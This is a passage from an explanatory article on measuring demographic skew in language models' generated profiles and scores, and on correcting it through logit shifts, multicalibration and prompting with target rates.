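The first measure was the share of a model's profiles for an occupation that had the most common gender. The median share was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, which means that in the typical occupation every profile had the same gender. It was 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. The second measure was entropy, which is 0 when everyone has the same gender, 0.53 when the split is 88% to 12%, and 1 when it is equal. Average entropy was 0.66 for the real occupations, while the models ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini.

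The order of the fields may contribute to this. The name comes before the gender, so the name has usually determined the character's gender before the model reaches that field. The token probabilities there would show near-certainty even for a model that varied its names. The relevant probability is the total over all the names the model might have written, which is much easier to estimate by generating profiles and counting the genders.

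In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, most profiles had the gender that is actually in the minority. In 20 of these, the occupation is mostly male but most of the profiles were of women. For example, women are 23% of US chefs but were 59% to 100% of the chefs in the models' profiles. Gemini had the most such cases, with 10. It made 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers women, when the actual shares are 15% and 20%.

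Repetition and reversal both move a model away from the target, but by different amounts. Women make up 23% of chefs, so the total variation distance from the actual rate is 0.23 if every chef a model writes is a man and 0.77 if every chef is a woman. A model that always chooses the real majority also fails base rate tracking, because it exaggerates the differences between occupations. If women hold 20% of the jobs in one occupation and 80% in another, this model gives women 0% and 100% of the jobs, a difference of 100 points instead of 60. Its errors of −20 and +20 points average to zero, so an average over occupations would hide them.

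Summaries across occupations can even differ in the direction of the error. Van der Linden and colleagues used regression to estimate how far four models depart from the actual rate at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women. When the models were pooled, their share of women was 6.1 points too low. In separate regressions, the share was 7 to 11 points too high for three models and 7.6 points too low for Gemini, although Gemini also had the most reversals. The results for individual occupations are more informative than these summaries.

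A model can match the real amount of variety and still get the rates wrong. Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26, close to the real workforce's 1.32, but its regression estimate for White workers was 44 percentage points too low at the median occupation, and 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Across all four models, the average shares of White and Black workers were about 31 and 9 points too low, while those of Hispanic and Asian workers were 17 and 12 points too high.

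Part of the shortfall for White workers probably comes from how the categories overlap. In the labour statistics a person can be both Hispanic and White, but fewer than 1% of the generated profiles had more than one label. Suppose 30% of the people in an occupation are Hispanic and all of them also count as White. A model that produced the right number of Hispanic workers but labelled them only "Hispanic" would seem to have too few White workers by 30 percentage points. This can't explain the shortfall for Black workers as easily, since far fewer people are both Black and Hispanic.

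The profiles also show how well the models reproduce the gender gap in pay. In the occupations with enough data, men's median earnings exceeded women's by $7,592. Three of the models usually gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries, and Gemini's median gap was $750. A model can therefore exaggerate one group difference and erase another in the same set of profiles.

All of these results are for one prompt, and wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked Command R+, a model from Cohere, for profiles that included political views. When only a name indicated gender, 24.6% of the men and 4.4% of the women were conservative. When the prompt stated the gender, the shares rose to 70% and 18%.

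### Where the skew enters in training

An audit of finished models can't show which stage of training produced the skew. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They compared the base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the copies saved after each of three further stages: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on tasks that software can check.

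They asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree, and didn't state the worker's gender. They collected 20 stories per prompt at each of four temperatures, for a total of 9,600. A second language model then labelled the gender of each main character. On another 9,600 stories in which the prompt did state the gender, it labelled 90.5% correctly, 5.5% incorrectly and the rest as "none". At that error rate, if a model wrote only about male carpenters, almost 6% of them could appear to be women.

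The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the number of women divided by the number of men, so the change in percentage depends on the starting point. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the share of women in an occupation from 50% to 76%, or from 5% to 14%. Post-training can therefore make women more common in general and still leave stereotypes in place. Carpenters and mechanics were still nearly always men, and nurses and secretaries were still the most likely to be women.

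In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the final model made characters women at a higher rate than in the 2025 labour statistics. The base model already did this, and the later stages widened the gap. Gadhia and colleagues had used the base model's behaviour to help choose the 15 occupations, which might have exaggerated the result, but they found the same tendency in nearly all of the 84 occupations they had considered.

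The trend across stages is less certain than it appears from the three odds ratios. Their 95% confidence intervals (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62) overlap too much to establish a further increase after the first stage. The first increase is larger, but some of it may come from a change in the prompts at the same point. The base model can't follow instructions, so it was given the opening of a first-person story to continue, while the later copies were asked to write one.

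The cause of the shift towards women is also unclear. In the example answers from the first stage, female words such as "she" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the selected occupations appeared mainly with men. Neither fact would lead us to expect the shift. Counting words in the training data is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a model generates.

### Why templates show an even split

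Another measure of gender associations gives results that seem to contradict these audits. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) inserted occupations and 11 pairs of gendered words, such as sister and brother, into fixed sentences such as "my sister started a career as a nurse". They tested five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models before fine-tuning two of them towards real-world rates. All five models seemed to associate men and women almost equally with every kind of job across 45 occupations.

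Their measure starts from the sentence loss, which is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. For each occupation, they calculated exp(−loss) for every sentence, added up the results separately for female and male words, and divided each total by the sum of the two. They then took half the KL divergence of these shares from an equal split. The averages ranged from 0.0004 (a split of about 52–48) to 0.002 (about 54–46). The researchers concluded that the models had no bias relative to equality.

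This result probably comes from the calculation, but the paper doesn't specify whether the loss is the total for the sentence or the average per token. Software for training language models commonly reports the average, and Shrestha and Srinivasan say that their loss reflects perplexity, a standard measure based on the average.

The choice makes a large difference. If a sentence has probability P, its total loss is −ln P, and exp(−loss) gives back P. If the sentence has n tokens, its average loss is −(ln P)/n, and exp(−loss) gives P to the power 1/n. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens and is nine times as probable with "sister" as with "brother". The total losses give a split of 90–10. With average losses, the ratio of 9 becomes 9^(1/8), or about 1.32, and the split becomes 57–43. The same thing happens at every level of skew:

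| Split from total losses | Split from average losses, 8 tokens |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 51–49 |
| 80–20 | 54–46 |
| 90–10 | 57–43 |
| 99–1 | 64–36 |

Averaging therefore pushes any model's result towards 50–50, and longer sentences push it further. With 16 tokens, even a 99–1 split becomes 57–43. Conversely, if the sentences had eight tokens, the reported results of 52–48 and 54–46 would correspond to splits of roughly 65–35 and 81–19 in the probabilities of whole sentences. These splits are far from equal, though they are only rough equivalents because the actual measure adds up many sentences of different lengths.

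Other results in the paper support this explanation. Shrestha and Srinivasan also tested three older BERT-type models, which predict a hidden word in a sentence. For these models, they used the probability of the gendered word itself instead of a loss averaged over the sentence. The divergences from equality were 0.032 to 0.096, which correspond to splits of about 67–33 to 78–22. They found near-perfect equality only where they used the sentence loss.

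For male-dominated occupations, the Llama and Qwen models had average divergences of 0.164 to 0.199 from the rates in labour statistics. A measure that returned 50–50 for every job would produce a divergence of 0.184 for an occupation that is 10% female. The reported divergences may therefore mostly reflect how far the labour statistics are from equality, rather than what the models have learned. That would also explain why models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters got nearly the same results.

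Recalculating the splits with total losses would show whether averaging is responsible. Some of the conflict might remain, because the audits of generated people used different models and because generation can add its own skew, for instance if the temperature is below 1. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same model. Until someone does that, near-equal template scores are not good evidence that a model will write about men and women equally often.

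### How much 100 generations can show

Counting the people a model generates avoids this problem but adds sampling noise. The formula for a survey's standard error also applies to stories that a model writes in separate requests. The table shows the results to expect from a model that matches the actual rate exactly.

| Actual share of women | Range for about 95% of samples of 100 | Margin of error with 100 | Margin of error with 10,000 |
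|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 82% to 94% | 6.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 9.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 23% | 15% to 31% | 8.2 points | 0.8 points |

A hundred stories are enough to show that a model which makes every chef a woman is wrong, but not to tell whether 88% or 92% of a model's nurses are women. Reducing the margin of error for nurses to two percentage points takes about 1,000 stories.

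Noise can also produce a false reversal. About 46% of US doctors are women, according to the labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used. A model that matched this rate exactly would still produce a majority of women in about 18% of samples of 100 profiles. With 10,000 profiles, the chance is negligible. For chefs, it is negligible even with 100. A tester who checks many occupations should also expect some false alarms. In 164 comparisons, a model that matched every rate exactly would fall outside the 95% range about eight times.

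Even a model that matches the target perfectly will have an average distance above zero when measured from samples, because chance errors in either direction count as distance. With 100 generations and an equal split between two outcomes, a perfect model has an average total variation distance of 0.04. For a survey question with five equally popular answers, the figure is 0.08. Imam's model, which predicts the shares directly, has a smaller average distance of 0.045, so 100 sampled answers per question would be too few to confirm a result that good on a single question. KL divergence can even be infinite if a group in the target is missing from the sample by chance. If 2% of the target is men, a perfect model will produce no men in 13% of samples of 100.

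## Correcting a model's probabilities after training

When testers find that a model's scores are wrong for a group, the easiest remedy is often post-processing, which changes the scores after the model has produced them and leaves the model unchanged. It works even with a model that runs on another company's servers. How much it can correct depends on whether the user knows only the group's base rate or also the outcomes for individual members. Because post-processing changes only scores, it doesn't correct bias in generated text, such as a tendency to write too many stories about female chefs.

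### Matching a group's published rate

Suppose a model gives a third of a group's members a score of 0.2, a third 0.4 and a third 0.6. The average is 0.40, but the group's published base rate is 0.30. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would correct the average, but it would turn any score of 0.05 into an impossible −0.05. The usual solution is to add the same constant to everyone's log-odds instead. A score p has odds of p/(1 − p) and log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number, so converting the adjusted log-odds back always gives scores between 0 and 1.

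Here the constant is about −0.49. Adding it to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by 0.61:

| Original score | Odds | Odds × 0.61 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Average 0.40 | | | Average 0.30 |

The average score rises steadily as the constant increases, so exactly one constant gives the target. A computer can find it by trial and error. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 don't change, because their log-odds are infinite. If a model writes "0%", the user first has to replace that with a small positive number.

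Forecasters of US voter turnout use this "logit shift" to reconcile predictions about individuals with known totals. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) shows that it approximates the probability Bayes' rule gives each person once the total is known. Suppose three people have chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of voting, and we learn that exactly one of them voted. Bayes' rule changes their chances to 0.10, 0.28 and 0.62, while shifting the log-odds until the scores average one-third gives 0.15, 0.33 and 0.52. With thousands of people the two methods nearly agree, because Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by a factor that depends on everybody else, and in a large group that factor is almost the same for each member. Rosenman and Olivella found that the approximation is best when the total covers many people and their true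 probabilities cluster symmetrically around 0.5.

After the shift, the group has mean calibration, and repeating the correction for every group produces base rate tracking. The shift doesn't change the order of people within the group, so a model that can't tell high earners from low earners still can't. It also doesn't guarantee calibration at each score. If the actual shares at the three scores were 5%, 25% and 60%, they would average 30%, but all three corrected scores would still be wrong.

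In the income test, a shift would probably help most with a model like Gemma 7B, which ranked people well but gave everyone a high probability of earning over $50,000. A shift helps less when a model's scores cluster too close to 0 and 1, as they did for many models after instruction tuning. A shift of −0.49 only changes 0.99 to 0.98, and it moves a score of 0.01 closer to 0.

### When base rates differ or change

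Shifting two groups' scores by different amounts can change how people in one group rank against people in the other, and a study of chest X-rays shows that the effect can be large. Models that detect a collapsed lung often rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested such a model on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain and patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. It ranked the patient with the collapsed lung higher in only 23% of pairs. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as though both groups had the same base rate, raised the figure to 73%. Every pair contained one patient from each group, so the whole gain came from moving the groups' scores relative to each other. The same correction lowered the figure from over 99% to 73% when the patients with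 a collapsed lung had drains and the other patients did not.

Kina and Petersen chose an equal target rate rather than the actual rates because they wanted a diagnosis that didn't depend on earlier treatment. Their method requires knowing each patient's group whenever the model is used, which the law may not allow for traits such as race or sex.

Base rates also change over time and between places. If scores were calibrated at a base rate of π and the rate is now π*, a standard formula multiplies everyone's odds by the new odds of the outcome divided by the old ones:

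new odds = old odds × [π*/(1 − π*)] / [π/(1 − π)].

This is again a constant shift in log-odds. It is right if people with the outcome have the same characteristics as before, and so do people without it. When a rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the formula gives a shift of −0.44 instead of −0.49, because a population with fewer positives also has fewer people with high scores, which lowers the average score before any correction. Fitting the shift to the new population's own scores would also give −0.44. A user should therefore fit it to the people the model is scoring now, not to an old test sample.

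Without such a correction, a change in one group's rate creates a gap between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compared methods that aim to remove demographic information from a model. When base rates changed between training and use, the gap in average error between groups grew for every method. A constant shift is also common in medical statistics. *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model to Predict the Risk for Cannabis* (2023) uses one to adapt a model of cannabis use disorder to two new datasets with different rates of the disorder, though it estimates the constant from individual outcomes.

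### Matching several overlapping groups

Correcting the scores by age can make them wrong by sex. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple procedure to prevent this that needs only group rates. It compares each group's average score with the group's rate in turn. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, it adds the difference to every member's score, and it repeats this until no group needs a correction. The scores then have mean calibration in every group, which researchers also call multiaccuracy. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a regression that finds one constant per group in a single step, with a version that works on the log-odds scale.

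Suppose a model gives everyone 0.30, and we know that the outcome is true of 20% of younger people, 40% of older people, 25% of women and 35% of men. The four combinations of age and sex are equally large. The procedure subtracts 0.10 for younger people and adds 0.10 for older ones, then subtracts 0.05 for women and adds 0.05 for men:

| | Corrected score | One possible set of actual rates |
|---|---|---|
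| Younger women | 0.15 | 10% |
| Younger men | 0.25 | 30% |
| Older women | 0.35 | 40% |
| Older men | 0.45 | 40% |

Both columns match all four published rates, so we can't use separate rates for age and sex to check whether the score for younger women is right. A user who cares about younger women needs a rate for that group.

### The multicalibration algorithm

A user who has data on individual outcomes can correct more than the average prediction. The simplest extension of the shift fits two numbers to each group, an intercept a and a slope b, so that the new log-odds are a + b × (old log-odds). *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does this separately for each diagnosis. A slope below 1 can correct an overconfident language model by pulling extreme scores towards the middle. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 0.9 becomes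 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25.

Adjusting two numbers can't correct every pattern of errors, and fitting them separately for each group works only if each person belongs to one group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to remove both limits. In their motivating example, a lender gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. If the lender's data could identify the members who would repay, multicalibration requires their scores to be accurate too.

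Requiring this for every possible group would take perfect prediction, as Stewart showed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require it only for groups that are reasonably large and that a simple computation can pick out, such as all combinations of four characteristics. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a starting score, either 0.5 or the score from an existing model.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bins.
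3. For each group and each bin, take the members of the group whose scores fall in that bin. Skip this set if it is too small.
4. Compare the set's average score with the share of its members who have the outcome. If they differ by more than a tolerance α, add the difference to every score in the set. Raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no set needs correcting, then replace each score with the average for its bin.

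Suppose an algorithm corrects the scores of 10,000 people with a tolerance of 0.05. Among women under 30, 500 have scores that average 0.30, but 210 of them, or 42%, have the outcome. The gap of 0.12 exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm adds 0.12 to all 500 scores. Some of these women are renters, and the change may make the scores for renters too high. The algorithm may then have to lower some of those scores on a later pass.

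It isn't obvious that this ever ends, since each correction can undo part of an earlier one. The proof uses squared error, the squared difference between a person's score x and outcome y, where y is 1 or 0. Let d be the amount that the algorithm adds to the scores of n people. Because d is the gap between their share of positives and their average score, Σ(y − x) = nd. Their total squared error therefore changes by

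Σ(y − x − d)² − Σ(y − x)² = nd² − 2d × nd = −nd².

Moving the predictions for a share γ of the population by at least α thus lowers the population's average squared error by at least γα². In the example, the predictions for 5% of people moved by 0.12, so the error falls by 0.05 × 0.0144 = 0.00072. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the average squared error starts at 0.25, and it can't go below 0. The algorithm can therefore make at most 0.25/(γα²) corrections, which is 10,000 if each correction moves the predictions for at least 1% of people by at least 0.05. A correction may spoil the calibration of another group, but it still lowers the average error across the population, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of predictions.

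For the same reason, multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy in the way that equalised odds can. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any existing model there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most slightly larger, and that any large change to the scores is an improvement. They give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalising error rates could mean understating their risk, whereas multicalibration requires accurate predictions for them and for everyone else. But the guarantee assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that it doesn't address unfair data. It also doesn't cover every later use of the scores. In a test of predicting race from names, *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) found that calibration made later estimates of gaps between groups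 more biased.

The algorithm also has to search through all the groups, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid some growth of this kind for arbitrary groups.

### How much data multicalibration needs

The squared-error argument assumes that we know the true share of positives in each set. In practice we estimate it from a sample, so a correction may reflect only chance variation. Measuring a share of about 30% to within five percentage points takes around 320 people. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its members are spread evenly over ten bins, each set contains 0.1% of the population, so getting 320 people in each set would take a random sample of about 320,000 people with known outcomes.

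Reusing the same sample makes this worse. Later sets depend on earlier corrections, so the algorithm can end up fitting chance patterns in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the problem with a technique from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current average score and gets back a slightly noisy version of the share of positives only if that average is clearly wrong. Detommaso and colleagues use larger sets. They check everyone in a group whose score is at or below a given value, or at or above it, instead of only those with that value. Scores that pass this check exactly at every value are normally calibrated at each value too.

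*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) answered an open question by proving that the number of people needed for multicalibration grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted calibration error. For ordinary calibration, it grows as 1/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many people for multicalibration and four times as many for calibration. Under the original multicalibration algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, the number grew as 1/ε⁷, so halving the error took 128 times as many people.

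In the upper bound, the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples it. For a short, fixed list of groups, it grows only as 1/ε². For example, three overlapping groups divide people into at most eight cells according to which groups they belong to, and a model can give everyone their cell's average. This doesn't need a large sample because the model ignores any information that distinguishes people in the same cell, much like the model that scored workers only by age.

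The method that first reached the 1/ε³ rate draws each score partly at random, so two identical applicants could get different scores, which would be hard for a lender to defend. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that a method that always gives the same person the same score can match this rate. The best earlier method without randomness had a rate of about 1/ε⁶. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) reports that randomness does help with a weaker condition that combines ordinary calibration with multiaccuracy.

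These rates describe worst cases and leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate a sample size. Small groups can also still have large errors, because *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* weights each group's error by its share of the population. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population meets the condition however wrong its scores are. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 within that group requires ε = 0.0005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error relative to each group's own size, which protects small groups better but requires more data as the smallest group shrinks.

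### When a simpler correction is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets of tables, images and text, including a version of the census income task. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups. For simple neural networks trained on tables, multicalibration did not improve calibration in the worst-calibrated group. It helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and it was most effective where data were plentiful, as with images and text. The results depended heavily on the algorithms' settings, so finding good settings took many runs.

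Two older methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, sometimes did nearly as well. Platt scaling fits one intercept and one slope to the whole population, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve that maps old scores to new ones. Neither uses groups or requires choosing settings, and both run quickly.

Such results are likely for models trained on the population they will score. Training rewards accurate probabilities, so a well-trained model already avoids most errors that could be detected from its inputs. Post-processing these models also leaves less data for training, because some must be set aside for the correction.

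Neither point applies to a general-purpose language model that scores people from a prompt. Nobody has trained it on the people it is scoring, and its scores may be badly calibrated, as most were in the income test. A user who collects labelled data can use all of it for the correction, because none is needed for training. The largest language model that Hansen and colleagues tested had only 90 million parameters, and they had fine-tuned it on the task. Their advice to try a simple method first still seems right for prompted models, but their finding that correction after training is often unnecessary probably doesn't apply.

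### Multicalibration in production

Meta uses multicalibration on a large scale. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGRAD* that companies had rarely adopted it because earlier algorithms required a list of groups, ran slowly when the list was long and could make predictions worse. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country. It trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outcome from these characteristics and the existing score, then adds the trees' output to the score's log-odds. Because the trees can combine the score with the characteristics, they can find a region such as "adults in one country with scores near 0.7" without anyone specifying it. The method then repeats these steps with the new scores.

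To avoid overfitting, MCGrad holds back part of the data and stops when another round would increase the error on that part. If the first round would already increase it, MCGrad keeps the original scores. Another rule prevents the trees from isolating small sets of people with scores close to 0 or 1, where a few identical outcomes could lead to an extreme prediction.

Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models in live tests on users. On another platform with more than 120 models, it reduced calibration error for 86.0% of them and log loss, a measure of the accuracy of probabilities, for 88.7%. These overall measures show that the correction usually helps a model and seldom harms it, but they don't show how well it works for the worst-calibrated group. On public datasets, the researchers measured calibration by group and found that it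 improved.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that methods of this kind reach multicalibration if each step can adjust a group's scores within one interval and the method continues until no such adjustment reduces the error. Earlier algorithms round the scores at every step, and the effects of a poor bin width can build up. Here a single rounding at the end is enough. Skipping it can leave large calibration errors, because scores that differ by a billionth count as different. The analysis doesn't show that the method needs less data than earlier ones.

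### Groups of questions

Most work that applies multicalibration to language models corrects the model's confidence in its own answers, so the groups consist of questions rather than people. Detommaso and colleagues, who did this in 2024, point out that confidence can be calibrated overall but too high for questions about academic citations and too low for questions about the capitals of US states.

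"Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs" groups prompts in two ways, since questions don't come with a list of characteristics. The first method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clusters prompts with similar numbers. The second has the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The paper then applies multicalibration to a set of answers that people had marked as good or bad. On several question-answering datasets, the corrected confidence scores were more accurate and better calibrated within groups than scores from existing methods.

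Grouping by topic can still hide errors. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined the reasoning that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, writes before its answer. They corrected its confidence by topic, then looked at computer-security questions with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%:

| Reasoning | Average confidence | Correct |
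|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The errors cancelled out, so the topic as a whole looked well calibrated. Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. A second language model assigned the labels. On four question-answering datasets, this reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. Groups based only on reasoning also improved calibration across topics.

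They also show that adding a group reduces error only if it reveals mistakes hidden within the existing groups. The reasoning doesn't have to accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as its features correlate consistently with errors. That correlation could break down if a developer rewarded the model for high corrected scores, so Fedorova and colleagues don't use the scores in training.

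*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The groups here consist of pairs of answers. The correction reduced known biases and improved the judges' performance on five datasets.

Good results for groups of questions are weak evidence of good results for groups of people. As Hansen and colleagues note, Detommaso and colleagues did not report results for protected groups. The two kinds of group coincide only when questions are grouped by the people they are about. Suppose a model is 70% confident about the birth dates of French and Thai politicians, and is right 85% of the time for the French and 55% for the Thais. With equal numbers of each, its confidence is calibrated for politicians overall, and the miscalibration appears only when the questions are grouped by nationality. Multicalibration would correct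 the stated confidence to 85% and 55%, but the model would still get more Thai birth dates wrong.

### Estimating a rate in a new population

Multicalibration can also help when we don't already know a group's rate and want to estimate it. For example, a researcher might use a language model to label a sample of texts and then estimate what share of all texts has some property. The standard approach is to measure the model's error rates on examples with known labels and adjust the count accordingly.

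Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that this adjustment fails under covariate shift, where the mix of characteristics changes but the chance of the outcome for people with given characteristics does not. In the earlier income example, the false positive rate was higher for older workers than for younger ones. A state with more older workers will therefore have a higher overall false positive rate, and an adjustment based on the original rate will be wrong.

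Ordinary calibration fails for the same reason. If half of workers are younger and half are older, and 20% of the younger workers and 40% of the older ones earn over $50,000, a score of 0.30 for everyone is calibrated. In a state where 80% of workers are older, the true rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%, but the average score is still 0.30. A model calibrated for each age group has the correct average score of 0.36, because its average changes with the mix of ages.

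Linder and colleagues prove that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate under covariate shift. In a simulation, the error of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while that of a multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment in US states from the American Community Survey and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) similarly extends the guarantee. It also cites earlier findings that multicalibrated models do at least as well as the usual method of reweighting the data to resemble the new population, and often better. A single multicalibrated model can serve many populations without the new weights that reweighting requires for each one.

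The result depends on the assumption of covariate shift. If only 30% of older workers in the new state earn over $50,000, the true rate is 28%, but a model calibrated by age elsewhere still estimates 36%. Linder and colleagues therefore advise that the calibration data cover the main ways in which the populations may differ. The formula for changing base rates rests on a different assumption, that people with the outcome look the same in both populations. If older workers earn less in the new state because wages are lower there, both assumptions may fail, and the user needs some outcome data from that state.

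### Calibrating without individual outcomes

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that a user can sometimes calibrate scores without a record of each person's outcome. This can be done even when nobody's outcome is recorded, if the user has the characteristics of people from two populations with known, different base rates.

Suppose 60% of people in one district and 20% in another have the outcome. A set of interest, such as women who score between 0.5 and 0.6, contains 10% of the first district's people and 6% of the second's. Let a be the share of all positives who belong to this set and b the share of all negatives. Then

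0.6a + 0.4b = 0.10 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.06,

which gives a = 0.14 and b = 0.04. In a population where 30% have the outcome, positives in the set make up 0.3 × 0.14 = 4.2% of everyone, and negatives make up 0.7 × 0.04 = 2.8%. The outcome is therefore true of 60% of the set, so its scores are slightly low. Repeating this for every group and score gives enough information to run multicalibration.

This is an exception to the rule that group rates can't reveal calibration at each score, but it requires a strong assumption. The positives in the two districts must have the same mix of characteristics, and so must the negatives. Two age groups or two countries would rarely meet this condition. The base rates must also differ widely. If they were 42% and 38%, the difference would be a tenth as large, and sampling errors would have about ten times the effect.

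Futami and Ishida treat other kinds of incomplete data in the same way, including a sample of known positives combined with a sample of people whose outcomes are unknown. In experiments on real data, their estimates of calibration error could track those based on complete outcomes, and corrections based on the incomplete data could improve calibration.

### Correcting for equal error rates

Post-processing can also aim at equalised odds, but this reduces accuracy more. In the earlier example of younger and older workers, predicting "over $50,000" for everyone who scores 0.6 gives false positive rates of 10% for younger workers and 40% for older workers, and false negative rates of 40% and 10%. We can equalise these rates by switching a random 23% of the younger workers who score 0.1 to "over $50,000" and a random 23% of the older workers who score 0.6 to "under". All four error rates are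 then about 31%.

The correction lowers accuracy from 84% to 69% for younger workers and from 72% to 69% for older ones. Predicting "under $50,000" for everyone would also equalise the error rates and would be slightly more accurate, at 70% overall. Better information about individuals would reduce the loss of accuracy.

The method in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* trains a small classifier on a language model's predictions. It can make this kind of correction even when the user doesn't know each person's group. For the income task, the method first prompts the language model to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. It then prompts the model to predict the person's race, once assuming the income is above $50,000 and once assuming it is below. Multiplying the probabilities of these answers gives a probability for every combination of race and income. A regression calibrates these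 probabilities against a set of people whose race and income are on record, and the classifier takes the calibrated probabilities as inputs.

In use, the classifier needs only the language model's estimates, so nobody has to supply an applicant's race, though the prediction still depends on race indirectly. The researchers tested the method on five datasets with three open models and GPT-4o. OpenAI returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers gave any missing answer a log-probability of −50, which makes its probability practically zero. When few labelled examples were available, the classifiers balanced accuracy and fairness better than ones trained directly on the original tables.

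## Giving a model group statistics by prompt, by sampling or by training

Correcting a model's scores doesn't change who appears in its stories or how it answers as a simulated survey respondent. To make repeated outputs match a target distribution, a user must change the prompt, sample the attribute separately or retrain the model. Retraining takes the most work, so it is only worth doing if it works better than the easier methods, including looking up the rate in a published table.

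### Stating the rates in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model the target, for example that 88% of the nurses should be women. Jiang and colleagues tested this on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 25 UK and 14 US occupations, they asked for a worker's gender in 100 differently worded prompts, with and without the target rates. They ran similar tests for race and mood.

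Averaged over all the tests, stating the rates made every model less accurate. The error rose from 0.267 to 0.311 for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, and from 0.222 to 0.250 for Llama 3.1 8B. All four models came closer to equal shares of five racial groups but moved further from an equal mix of three moods. Qwen2.5-7B's error for mood rose to 0.444, which is the error of a model that gives every worker the same mood. Telling the models to follow real-world statistics, without giving any figures, increased the error for gender in all eight comparisons.

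Larger models have failed in the same way. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models to write descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator. Each prompt stated the US Census rates for gender and race, and each model received 1,000 separate requests. Here are the results for four of the models:

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Scout |
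|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.5% | 25.0% | 39.6% | 70.7% | 97.2% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 42.9% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 4.7% |

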